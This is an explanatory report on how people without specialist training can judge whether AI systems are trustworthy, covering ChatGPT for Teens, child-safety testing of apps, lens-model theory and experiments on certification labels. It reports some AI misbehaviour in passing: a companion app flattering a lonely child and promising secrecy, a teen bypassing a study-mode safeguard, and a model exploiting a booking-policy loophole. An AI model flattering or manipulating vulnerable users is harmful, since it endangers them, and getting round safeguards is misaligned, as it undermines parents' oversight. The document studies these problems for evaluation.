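# Tools that help people without specialist training judge whether an AI system can be trusted

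## What there is to judge, and who has to judge it

An AI system is trustworthy for a given task to the extent that it has the competence, honesty and safety that would justify relying on it. Laboratories estimate these properties by running many test inputs through a system and scoring the outputs. Most people who must decide whether to rely on a system cannot do this. A parent, a teacher or a hospital's purchasing officer has only what the product shows them, what its maker has published, and what other people report about it. To help them, companies, charities, universities and public bodies have built tools such as labels, ratings, leaderboards, confidence marks inside chatbots, simple test kits and checklists. These tools differ considerably in ease of use, and even more in the evidence behind them.

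### A parent choosing a chatbot

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a parent who links an account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, choose Study Hours in which a tutoring mode is on by default, and receive safety notifications "in limited high-risk situations". To judge the product, the parent can read the announcement, look at the settings, try the chatbot for an evening, and look up an outside review. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, gives the product its worst grade, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18.

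Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* that parents cannot read their teenager's private chats. Parents also do not know what triggers a notification or how often one fails to arrive. OpenAI has published no safety data on individual features that a family or school could use to check them.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers from the outside. Its testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent account, and wrote explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that two accounts need to stay linked for about three hours before alerts can reach the parent, and it has since added this to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but others had not, and the testers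 still concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of any one. Accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts in all. A teenager could also get around Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. Other protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but nothing on the settings page would help a parent guess which protections worked and which didn't.

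### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for several things in this story. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) separates them. Trustworthiness is a property of the system that nobody can observe directly. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's belief about how trustworthy the system is, which may be wrong. People form this belief from cues, which are anything they can observe, such as a company logo, a reported accuracy figure, a label or a mistake last week. The paper also introduces the trustworthiness assessment model, which describes how cues connect actual and perceived trustworthiness. Trust is the willingness to depend on the system and accept the risk. It is calibrated when it matches how much the system deserves it. A parent who read the August announcement and stopped worrying had high trust in the alerts,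 but judging by Common Sense Media's evidence, that trust was badly calibrated.

Overreliance, by contrast, is something people do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, include both accepting a wrong output and handing over a decision that the system should not make. Accepting wrong outputs is easier to study, because an experimenter can plant an error and count how many people accept it. From here on, "overreliance" refers only to accepting wrong outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is the opposite failure, ignoring a system that is right.

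Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Someone short of time may use a system they distrust, and someone who trusts a system may still do the job by hand because an error would be too serious. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recorded both how often participants used the AI system's predictions and how willing they felt to rely on it, and set out to test whether the two were correlated. If a label makes people report more trust, that alone is not evidence that they judge the system any better.

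### Trustworthy at what, and for whom

Whether a system is trustworthy depends on who is relying on it. Schlicker and colleagues imagine software that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two patients both require 90% accuracy, the one with light skin would be right to trust the software and the one with dark skin would be right not to. The user's skill also matters. A novice who would do worse alone might reasonably accept 85%, while an expert would want 95%.

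Chatbots make this harder to keep in mind, because people type every kind of question into the same text box. In an assessment of chatbots as mental health support, Common Sense Media (2025) warned that teenagers and parents who see a chatbot help well with homework may unconsciously assume it is equally reliable in a crisis. A single overall score can also lead people to assume that a chatbot is equally reliable at every task.

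Accuracy is also only part of trustworthiness. Research on trust between people in organisations, which Schlicker and colleagues build on, divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (meaning well towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Whether or not software can mean well, its conduct can serve or harm the person using it. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports on 11 apps that its testers approached the way a 10- or 15-year-old would. One app gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis hotline that had not worked since 2023, a factual error of the kind an accuracy test can catch. Another told a lonely 10-year-old "I'd choose you every day" and promised to keep her secret. That response contains no factual error for an accuracy test to catch. In KORA's results, whether an app flattered the child predicted its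 safety better than any other behaviour.

### How a model test works

Behavioural evidence, the record of what a system did when given inputs, comes mostly from tests that follow the same general steps. The tester first decides what to measure. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (ten governments and the bodies they fund to study AI), asks testers to define this precisely before they run anything. The tester then assembles inputs, sends them to the model, records the outputs, applies a scoring rule to each one, and combines the scores into a figure. A fixed set of inputs with its scoring rule is called a benchmark.

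For the crisis test in Common Sense Media's review, three child and adolescent psychiatrists went through 390 mental-health prompts and marked 201 as calling for a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the August launch and scored every reply on several points. The share of the 201 replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Whether the product seems to have got better or worse therefore depends on which figure a reader sees. The averages also hide large differences between topics. The hotline share dropped from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% on substance-use prompts. Common Sense Media concedes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused any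 of these changes.

Somebody or something has to apply the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, compares three options:

- Computer code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it marks down good answers that take an unexpected form.
- Human experts set the standard, and they are slow and expensive.
- An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a written criterion, can cope with free text at scale. Its verdicts vary from run to run, so someone has to check it against human graders.

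The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise wants automated scores checked against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate inclines testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

KORA used a language model playing a child to talk to each app, and an LLM judge to grade the conversations. Of 1,144 conversations, 47% failed. KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk like a real one, and that short conversations miss an attachment that grows over weeks. Its testers also inspected what a parent would see, such as sign-up, settings and privacy policy, and these looked safer than the conversations did, which is a second, independent hint that settings pages are a poor guide to how safe an app is.

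The last step is combining scores, and readers of the final figure rarely learn what choices this involved. Models give different outputs to the same input, so testers repeat each task. A system that succeeds three times in four will score about 98% if it needs to get only one of three attempts right, but about 42% if it needs to get all three right. Anthropic recommends the stricter measure for products whose customers expect the same behaviour every time, which seems to include most products a parent or a doctor might use.

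Developers publish results like these in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and limits. OpenAI's system cards now include results for users under 18 on subjects including self-harm, eating disorders and violence. These results are useful, and Common Sense Media credits OpenAI for including them. But parents can't tell from how a model handles difficult prompts whether the alerts work. They are choosing a product that includes age estimation, notifications and settings as well as the model.

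Many models now also work as agents, using other software to carry out tasks such as booking, buying and editing files. Judging an agent requires checking what it did as well as what it wrote. If it reports that it has booked a flight, for example, someone has to check that the reservation exists in the airline's database. Even a check of the final result can mislead. In a flight-booking test described by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the booking policy and served the customer better than the test's designers had planned for. Software bugs can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Partly for this reason, Britain's AI Security Institute now reads the full transcripts of agents' work as well as counting successes, but few lay users have time to read them.

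### Lay and professional evaluators

Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, name regulators, auditors, adopters, users and the people AI systems make decisions about as those who must judge these systems. They add that developers tend to disclose broad categories of training data but withhold the specifics, which leaves all these groups short of information.

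A lay evaluator has no training in AI or in testing it. They usually have a small, personal decision to make, such as whether a child should use an app or whether to trust an answer about a rash. They have minutes to decide and can see only what any customer sees. A professional evaluator judges AI systems as part of a job. A hospital buyer, for example, chooses on behalf of thousands of patients, and an auditor has to defend a finding afterwards. Professionals may have weeks, and can ask a vendor for documents or pay for tests, but they may still not be able to see how a system works internally. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts over about ten weeks, with help from psychiatrists, and had to infer what triggers an alert by using ordinary user accounts.

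Much of the difficulty lies where the two groups overlap. Teachers and clinicians, for example, have professional duties but usually no training in testing AI, and most written guidance is not aimed at them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the American standards agency NIST, names technical staff as its main audience. It lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists as readers of the reports those staff produce.

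### The families of tools

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, counted 938 entries on July 17, 2025, but that number overstates how much is useful to a parent. Most of the tools are for people who build AI systems. OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains that "tool" covers almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, from program code to staff workshops, and that an automated process adds popular software projects. Only 24 of the 938 entries were trust or quality marks, and even those mainly addressed data scientists, developers and business leaders. In a disclaimer in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the OECD says it neither vets nor endorses the tools.

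The tools that could help someone judge a system fall into five families, only some of which rest on evidence of how the system behaves. ALTAI, for instance, collects an organisation's own answers about its system. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes it as a self-assessment organised around seven requirements.

| Family | What the user does | What evidence lies beneath | Example |
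|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reads a mark or grade when choosing | Someone else's assessment against a set standard | TrustedMCP: A to D security grades for the connectors that link AI agents to outside data and tools |
| Marks inside the chat | Notices a signal beside an answer and decides whether to check it | An estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, or a source the user can open | Certainty indicators, which can change how far people overrely |
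| Tools for testing a system oneself | Supplies data or questions and reads the results | Whatever the user has just collected | AI Bias Auditing Tool: a beginner uploads a table of decisions and sees approval rates by group |
| Public ratings and leaderboards | Looks up a product or compares several | Test conversations, benchmark scores, expert review | KORA's A to E grades for 11 apps that children use |
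| Checklists and reporting formats | Works through set questions and files the answers | Documents and the organisation's own account, sometimes with test results | ALTAI |

The categories overlap. ImpactBench, for example, turns simulated conversations into a one-page label, so it combines the kind of evidence used for a rating with the format of a label.

Two questions apply to every tool in the table. The first is whether it makes people's judgement more accurate. Testing this requires a trial with both trustworthy and untrustworthy systems, because a tool that raises trust in both equally doesn't help people tell them apart. The second is whether the evidence behind the tool deserves the weight people give it. A parent might understand an A to E grade perfectly and still choose badly if the grade is based on a simulated child who doesn't talk like real children.

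## Theories of how people judge an AI system

People can misjudge an AI system because the evidence they see is poor or because they misread good evidence, and these two failures need different remedies. Psychologists had already faced this problem when studying how people judge each other, since nobody can see honesty or intelligence directly either. Schlicker and colleagues based their trustworthiness assessment model on that research. The model describes how one person assesses a system and how judgements then pass between developers, certifiers, buyers and users.

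### What has to go right for one person

Everyone who judges a system has requirements for it, though these are often vague. Schlicker and colleagues picture them as a list of boxes. The person ticks a box if she thinks the system meets that requirement, crosses it if she thinks it doesn't, and leaves it blank if she can't tell. Her completed list is the system's perceived trustworthiness. Its actual trustworthiness is the list as someone who knew everything about the system would complete it. Her judgement is accurate to the extent that the two lists match.

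She has to fill in her list from cues, and how well she does this depends on four conditions. The cues must be relevant, meaning they vary with the property she cares about, and they must be available to her. She must also detect them and use them well, giving each about the weight it deserves.

The melanoma software described earlier is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, and a patient with dark skin requires 90%. If nine in ten of the developer's test images showed light skin, the overall accuracy would be 93.5%. That figure is a misleading cue for her because it is above 90%, while the accuracy on dark skin, which is the cue she needs, is below it. A friendly cartoon doctor on the start screen would not help her judge the software, because any developer can add one, however accurate the software is, but people tend to trust systems more when they seem human.

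The figure for dark skin is available only if the developer calculated and published it. Even then, it may sit behind a faint link that a worried patient in a hurry won't notice. If she does find it, she may not use it. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which a few personal experiences with a system swayed lay people more than the results of large-scale testing did. If the app was right about her sister's mole last month, the patient may give that more weight than the 80% figure.

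Any one of these failures can lead the patient to misjudge the system, but not all of them are her fault. If the developer never published the figure for dark skin, a patient who relied on the 93.5% figure reasoned sensibly from the information she had. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, her judgement was justified but inaccurate. Much the same is true of the parent who trusted OpenAI's safety alerts, and a course in critical thinking would have done little to help either of them.

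Two patients with the same items ticked on their lists may still trust the software to different degrees, because people differ in how many ticks they need before they will depend on a system.

### How judgements travel

Few patients would look up accuracy figures. Most rely on what other people think of the software. Schlicker and colleagues call this a secondary cue because it comes from somebody else's assessment, whereas a primary cue comes from the system itself. Secondary cues save people a lot of work, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them.

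Suppose the developer of the melanoma software sets out to beat the best existing product on average accuracy. The developer succeeds, reports the average of 93.5% and leaves out the breakdown by skin colour. A certifier whose standard is 90% overall grants the software a certification label. A hospital manager who wants shorter waiting lists sees the label and buys the software. A nurse notices that the doctors seem happy with it and tells the patient so. The patient now has three apparently separate reasons to trust the software, the label, the hospital's endorsement and the nurse's word, but all three depend on the average. She needs to know how accurate the software is for her own skin colour.

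Nobody in this chain had to lie, though people sometimes do. Schlicker and colleagues mention the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Mismatched standards are probably harder to catch than fraud, because everyone may believe they agree. Two people can both want software to be fair, but one may mean that it should treat everyone alike and the other that those who contribute more should get more. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want any label that calls a system trustworthy to include a summary of the standards behind it. They also suggest expiry dates for cues such as accuracy figures, because a system can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. For example, software that identifies viruses gets worse as the viruses mutate.

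### The lens model and its equation

The part of the theory about individuals goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who in the mid-twentieth century described judgement as looking at the world through a lens made of cues, with the truth on one side and the person's judgement on the other. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate this with three pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides. The cues were nine features of the slides, and the truth was how many months each patient survived. Lens studies measure accuracy as the correlation between judgements and truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation, and the pathologists' accuracy was about 0.

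The usual method, which *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out, is to fit two regressions to the same cases. One finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the truth. The other finds the weighted sum of the same cues that best predicts the person's judgements. If the second term discussed below is left out, accuracy then breaks down into three parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs

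- Re is how well the cues predict the truth: the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum.
- G is how well the person's weighting matches the right one: the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- Rs is how consistently the person applies her weighting. Someone who sees the same evidence twice and gives a different verdict each time has a low Rs.

In the trustworthiness assessment model's terms, Re roughly covers whether cues are relevant and available, and G and Rs cover whether the person detects them and uses them well.

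Splitting accuracy up like this helps to locate the cause of errors. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' assessments of patients' risk from written cases with their assessments in realistic physical simulations. The nurses were less accurate in the simulations. G was lower but they were just as consistent, so the problem was how they weighed the vital signs and symptoms, and training them to be more consistent would not have fixed it.

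The full equation has a second term:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is high when a person notices something true that a weighted sum of the cues doesn't capture, for instance that two symptoms are dangerous together even though each looks harmless alone. The short equation omits the term containing C, which amounts to assuming that C is zero. Kaufmann and colleagues omit it because earlier research found that C averaged only 0.08.

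### Why evidence sets a ceiling

A user with a G of 0.9 and an Rs of 0.8 weighs the cues almost correctly and fairly consistently. If the cues have an Re of 0.5, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The table shows how different improvements would change her accuracy.

| Situation | G | Re | Rs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Same weighting, applied with perfect consistency | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
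| Perfect interface and perfect user | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Better evidence, same user | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Even the clearest interface cannot raise her above 0.50 with the original evidence, but better evidence raises her to 0.58 without correcting any of her faults.

None of the three factors can exceed 1, so their product can't be larger than the smallest of them. A clearer label or some training can raise G, and a checklist can raise Rs by making people apply the same weights every time. But designers of labels and chat windows can do little about Re, which depends on what the testers measured and how closely it tracks the behaviour the user cares about. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, Re falls.

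An interface can raise the ceiling by raising Re if it brings out good evidence that already exists, as when an app moves the accuracy figure for dark skin to its front page. It can't do this if nobody ever tested the app's accuracy on dark skin. The ceiling also leaves out the C term. With C at its usual 0.08, this hardly matters, since the user in the example would score 0.40 instead of 0.36. With C at 0.5, she would score 0.62, which is above the ceiling of 0.50. The ceiling therefore applies only to people who judge by something like a weighted sum, which seems to describe most people in most lens studies. A gifted judge can exceed it using the same cues, but is still limited by the information in them.

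It is also unclear whether the ceiling is what usually limits people's accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues pooled 31 studies in which doctors, loan officers, teachers, weather forecasters, students and others made judgements without feedback. Average accuracy was 0.39, with G at 0.63, Re at 0.73 and Rs at 0.77. (These three averages multiply to 0.35 because averages of separate factors don't exactly reproduce the average product, and because C is left out.) The evidence (Re) was fairly good, and people's weighting of it (G) was the lowest of the three. Perfect judges could have reached about 0.73 with the same evidence, while the same judges with perfect evidence would have reached only about 0.49. Correcting for measurement error raises all the figures but leaves G the lowest. Experts did no better than students overall (0.37 against 0.40), though the two groups mostly judged different things.

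None of the 31 studies was about judging AI systems. If cues about AI were as good as those in the average lens study, teaching people to read them would help most. If they are much worse, as in the worked example, better testing is needed first. Researchers can't tell from the equation which is true, but they can use it to identify what they would have to measure to find out.

### Quick and careful judgement

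*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticises the regression approach for modelling the result of a judgement and leaving out the thinking that produced it. Liao and Sundar (2022) try to describe that thinking in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*. Their MATCH model is named after the underlying model, affordances (the features of a system through which users encounter cues), trustworthiness, cues and heuristics.

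Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as "certified products are safe", "computers make fewer mistakes than people", or "a system that explains itself must be clever". People fall back on them when they are unable or unmotivated to examine the evidence carefully. Liao and Sundar don't think this is always a mistake. Nobody can examine everything, and a rule of thumb does no harm if it usually holds.

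They illustrate this with an imaginary app called HealthChecker, which suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and sends them to the patient's doctor. Jessie, the doctor, can compare a suggestion with her own diagnosis. Eric, a patient who likes new technology, can't, so he may accept it because he thinks computers are reliable or because it agrees with what he already suspected. An explanation of which symptoms counted most would help Jessie spot an error, but Eric might simply be impressed that the app gave an explanation. A better cue for him would be Jessie's ratings of the app's past diagnoses, since following a doctor's opinion about a diagnosis tends to work. For tool designers, this means that a cue that improves one group's judgement can make another's worse.

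All this assumes that the developer is honest. To guard against dishonest developers, Liao and Sundar borrow the idea of costly signalling from evolutionary biology. Animals have reasons to deceive each other, and the signals that stay reliable are those that an animal without the advertised quality couldn't produce. A developer can display an accuracy figure for almost nothing, whereas a record of successful audits or endorsements from others takes time and money. Liao and Sundar therefore want the industry to favour expensive cues, though they admit that this would put small companies at a disadvantage.

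The argument has a gap, however. A signal separates good systems from bad ones only if it costs more to produce for a bad one. Passing an outside audit meets this condition if a poor system would fail it. Several of the cues that Liao and Sundar count as expensive, such as thorough documentation and features for customising the app, don't obviously meet it, because a rich company can buy them for a bad product as easily as for a good one. Documentation has also become much cheaper since 2022 because language models can draft it. HealthChecker's certificate comes from a review board inside the company that makes the app. Liao and Sundar judge that Eric would be right to take it as a good sign, but they assume that the company is truthful, and a sceptical patient would want to know whether it is.

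### How well the theories hold up

Both theories refer to accurate or well-calibrated judgements, which requires some truth to compare the judgements with. The pathologists' judgements were compared with months of survival. There is no agreed measure of an AI system's trustworthiness, and Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, find that scholars disagree about whether trustworthiness is an objective property or something people perceive. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, argues that developers should have to justify which attributes they measure, which metrics they use and how they combine them into one score.

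Schlicker and colleagues accept that nobody can measure actual trustworthiness perfectly. They compare it to cognitive ability, which psychologists can't observe directly either but have defined, redefined and tested for with some success. This is a fair defence of the concept, but anyone who wants to put numbers into the lens equation has to measure something narrower, such as the share of a chatbot's medical answers that are correct. The result will then apply only to what was measured.

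People's beliefs about an AI system, on the other side of the lens, are hard to measure too. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay people saw 15 predictions by an AI system that assesses skin lesions and rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, so the researchers merged them. Estimated accuracy correlated with the other two at 0.87 and 0.91. Schlicker and colleagues had blamed earlier confusion on questionnaires that mix the concepts, but here the answers correlated strongly even though each concept had its own question. Perhaps rating everything at one sitting encourages this. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can, or even should, fully separate trust from expectations about what a system can do.

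Both models are also conceptual, as their creators acknowledge. Schlicker and colleagues concede that people may be unable to state their own requirements or name the cues they used, and that every concept in the model still needs testing. One objection is that the model can't help a designer decide what to show if everyone has different requirements. Schlicker and colleagues reply that requirements overlap because people draw on a shared understanding of what makes a system trustworthy.

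Some of the same researchers later studied this in *Trustworthy enough?* (Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues), which reports 51 interviews with 65 people about an AI "virtual doctor". Some trusted it completely, some not at all, and many said their trust depended on conditions. They differed in what they compared the system with, what they required of it and which cues they looked for. They cared a good deal about whether third parties had helped develop and test it, which fits the idea that people pass their judgements on to others. The differences in what people required fit less well with the claim that requirements overlap, and interviews can't show whether anyone judged the virtual doctor correctly.

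Two further studies used the model to predict how people would react to particular cues. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students and staff at a German university that offers its own chatbot, a commercial language model with a customised interface and few other changes. The 116 people who regularly used both it and ChatGPT trusted the university's chatbot more and noticed fewer false statements in it. Hannig and colleagues had expected this because they thought the university's logo would reassure people. But they didn't vary the logo, and the chatbots differed in other ways. For instance, ChatGPT permanently displays a warning that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot showed one only at login.

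Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, varied the cue. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. Depending on the group, the adviser was a human, an AI system with no stated checks, a certified AI system, or an AI system mathematically proven to function correctly. Average trust was 3.04 out of 5 for the system with the proof and 3.16 for the AI system with no stated checks. Neither this difference nor the one in money invested was statistically significant, although a proof should be about as relevant as a cue can be, since it covers every possible input and testing cannot. People given the proof did feel that they understood the adviser better.

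Participants then learned that their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years. This changed their trust substantially, although they also read that the market was partly responsible for the result. This is the pattern Schlicker and colleagues describe, in which one vivid experience counts for more than systematic evidence. The description of the proof may have weakened its effect by adding that a proof did not guarantee appropriate standards and processes. Because the adviser was fictional, the study could not compare people's beliefs with its actual trustworthiness.

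## Experiments on certification labels

A certification label can improve people's judgement only if they react to it and it goes mainly to systems that deserve it. Researchers have mostly studied how people react, usually with labels on hypothetical systems.

### How much labels raise trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research with 12 interviews and a census-representative survey of 302 people. Labels increased survey participants' trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them. The effect appeared for low-stakes uses, such as recommending music, and was stronger for high-stakes uses, such as screening job applications. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about a system's performance were harder to address.

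De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) followed this with three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes*. For Study 1, they recruited 128 people through social media and direct messages. Most were in their twenties or thirties and lived in Germany. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides whom to invite to an interview. Half also saw a "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of what it meant. Everyone then rated statements from 1 to 7. These measured cognitive trust (the belief that the system is competent), affective trust (the feeling that it means well, as in "MyJob cares about my well-being") and the intention to use systems like it.

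Study 2 repeated this with 232 people and added a third group, whose label also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group drew up for the European Commission. Study 3 used the label with the list, and its 846 participants were selected to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Some judged high-stakes systems and others low-stakes ones. The table shows how many points each label added compared with no label, adjusted for how well participants thought they understood AI.

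| Study | Label | Affective trust | Cognitive trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Simple | 1.53 | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 | With seven requirements | 1.97 | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3, low stakes | With seven requirements | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 3, high stakes | With seven requirements | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The label raised trust every time, but by very different amounts. The simple label's effect was about twice as large in Study 2 as in Study 1, even though the scenario and recruitment method were the same. The label with the list raised cognitive trust by 2.63 points in Study 2 and by about 0.8 in Study 3. Study 3 is probably the best guide, because its sample was the largest and the most like the general public. The gain in cognitive trust in that study was substantial, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

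The conditions in these experiments also favoured the label. Participants knew almost nothing else about MyJob and didn't have to find the label on a crowded screen. In Study 3, they read that a labelled system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", then rated how much they trusted it. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the label was new to people and that they didn't check whether participants had taken it in.

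Other researchers have found weaker evidence that labels raise trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, report that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among people who trusted the issuing institution. For older technology, Tausch and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which labels had no effect on trust and later work on online shops in which they did. Labels therefore don't reliably raise trust, and their effect seems to depend partly on who issues them.

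### High and low stakes

In Study 3, the high-stakes systems were MyJob and MyUni, which screens applications for degree courses. The low-stakes systems recommended music and television series. De Almeida and colleagues expected the label to matter more for the high-stakes systems, as Scharowski and colleagues had found, but the difference in the label's effect was not statistically significant on any measure. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat the label as a symbol of credibility and assume the certifier has already taken the risks into account. They therefore propose that one label could serve many kinds of product.

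The study's design may also explain the result. An imaginary job application may not feel very important. When asked how much the outcome would matter to them, participants gave an average score of 4.32 out of 7 for MyJob and 2.96 for its low-stakes counterpart, so even the "high" stakes were close to the middle of the scale. Each participant also saw only one level of stakes, which makes a difference between levels harder to detect than if the same people had rated both.

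The two studies may be consistent. In Study 3, the label added 0.55 points to intention to use at low stakes and 0.72 at high stakes, and Scharowski and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these effects runs from −0.22 to 0.56. The label's true effect on intention could therefore be twice as large at high stakes as at low stakes, even though Study 3 did not detect a difference.

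### Systems without a label

A label can also affect how people see products that don't have one. Each participant in Study 3 rated two systems. One group saw a label on the first system and none on the second, while a comparison group saw no label on either. Both groups read that such labels exist and that the second system had not received one.

For the second system, which had no label, cognitive trust averaged 3.92 in the group that had just seen a label and 4.21 in the comparison group. Intention to use was 3.03 and 3.32, respectively. Affective trust was also slightly lower in the group that had seen a label, but not significantly. Although both groups saw the same system, its loss in cognitive trust was more than a third as large as the labelled system's gain.

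People who have not yet seen any labels seem to assume that a product is moderately trustworthy. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people to rate hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants, first with no label and then with one that graded data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Higher grades increased trust and reduced anxiety. Participants had trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those graded intermediate. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, found the same with 100 people and a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness.

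Pfeuffer calls this middling trust unjustified, which seems too harsh. A middling score is a sensible guess when someone knows nothing about a product, and it's a mistake only if most unlabelled products are much better or worse than that.

Pfeuffer's argument for graded labels is stronger. If a product lacks a pass-or-fail label, a buyer can't tell whether it failed the assessment or its maker never applied. A low grade shows that the product was assessed and did poorly. But few companies would volunteer to display a low grade, so this advantage probably depends on a law requiring it.

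### What a label tells you

A label is weaker evidence that a system is good when many bad systems also get it. Suppose there are 100 good systems and 100 bad ones, and a certifier labels 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Then 150 systems carry the label, and 90 of them are good. A buyer who sees the label should raise her estimate that the system is good only from 50% to 60%.

The next table keeps the good systems' pass rate at 90% and varies the bad systems' pass rate. It assumes that the certifier has assessed all 200 systems.

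| Share of bad systems that get the label | Chance that a labelled system is good | Chance that an unlabelled system is good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

How much a label should raise a buyer's confidence also depends on the share of systems that are good. If one system in five is good, a label from the certifier that passes 60% of bad systems raises the chance that a system is good from 20% to only 27%.

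With this certifier, a missing label is more informative than a label, since it lowers the chance that a system is good from 50% to 20%. But if certification is voluntary and only one company in ten applies, regardless of how good its system is, an unlabelled system has about a 49% chance of being good, so the buyer learns almost nothing from the missing label. The loss of trust in Study 3 would then be a mistake, and it would most hurt companies that can't afford certification or are still waiting for it. De Almeida and colleagues warn that slow or biased certification would make this problem worse.

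A second label helps only if it adds new evidence. If two certifiers had the same pass rates and made independent errors, their labels would together raise the buyer's estimate from 50% to 69%. If both relied on the same test report, the estimate would stay at 60%, the level it reached after the first label.

### Whether labels improve judgement

De Almeida and colleagues and Pfeuffer both used fictional systems, so they could not vary how good the labelled systems really were. Pfeuffer deliberately chose hypothetical products to study perceived trustworthiness separately from actual trustworthiness. That design is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't show whether labels make people's judgement more accurate.

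One experiment varied whether an AI system was reliable as well as whether it was certified. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary on an AI consultancy's website, describes this online study, in which 644 people used the system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant towards it. After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been, and certification no longer had a direct effect. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust in it.

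The label in this study thus raised initial trust in a system that might be unreliable, and experience with the system then corrected that trust. This is tolerable if the system's mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, but a job applicant whom a certified system wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake.

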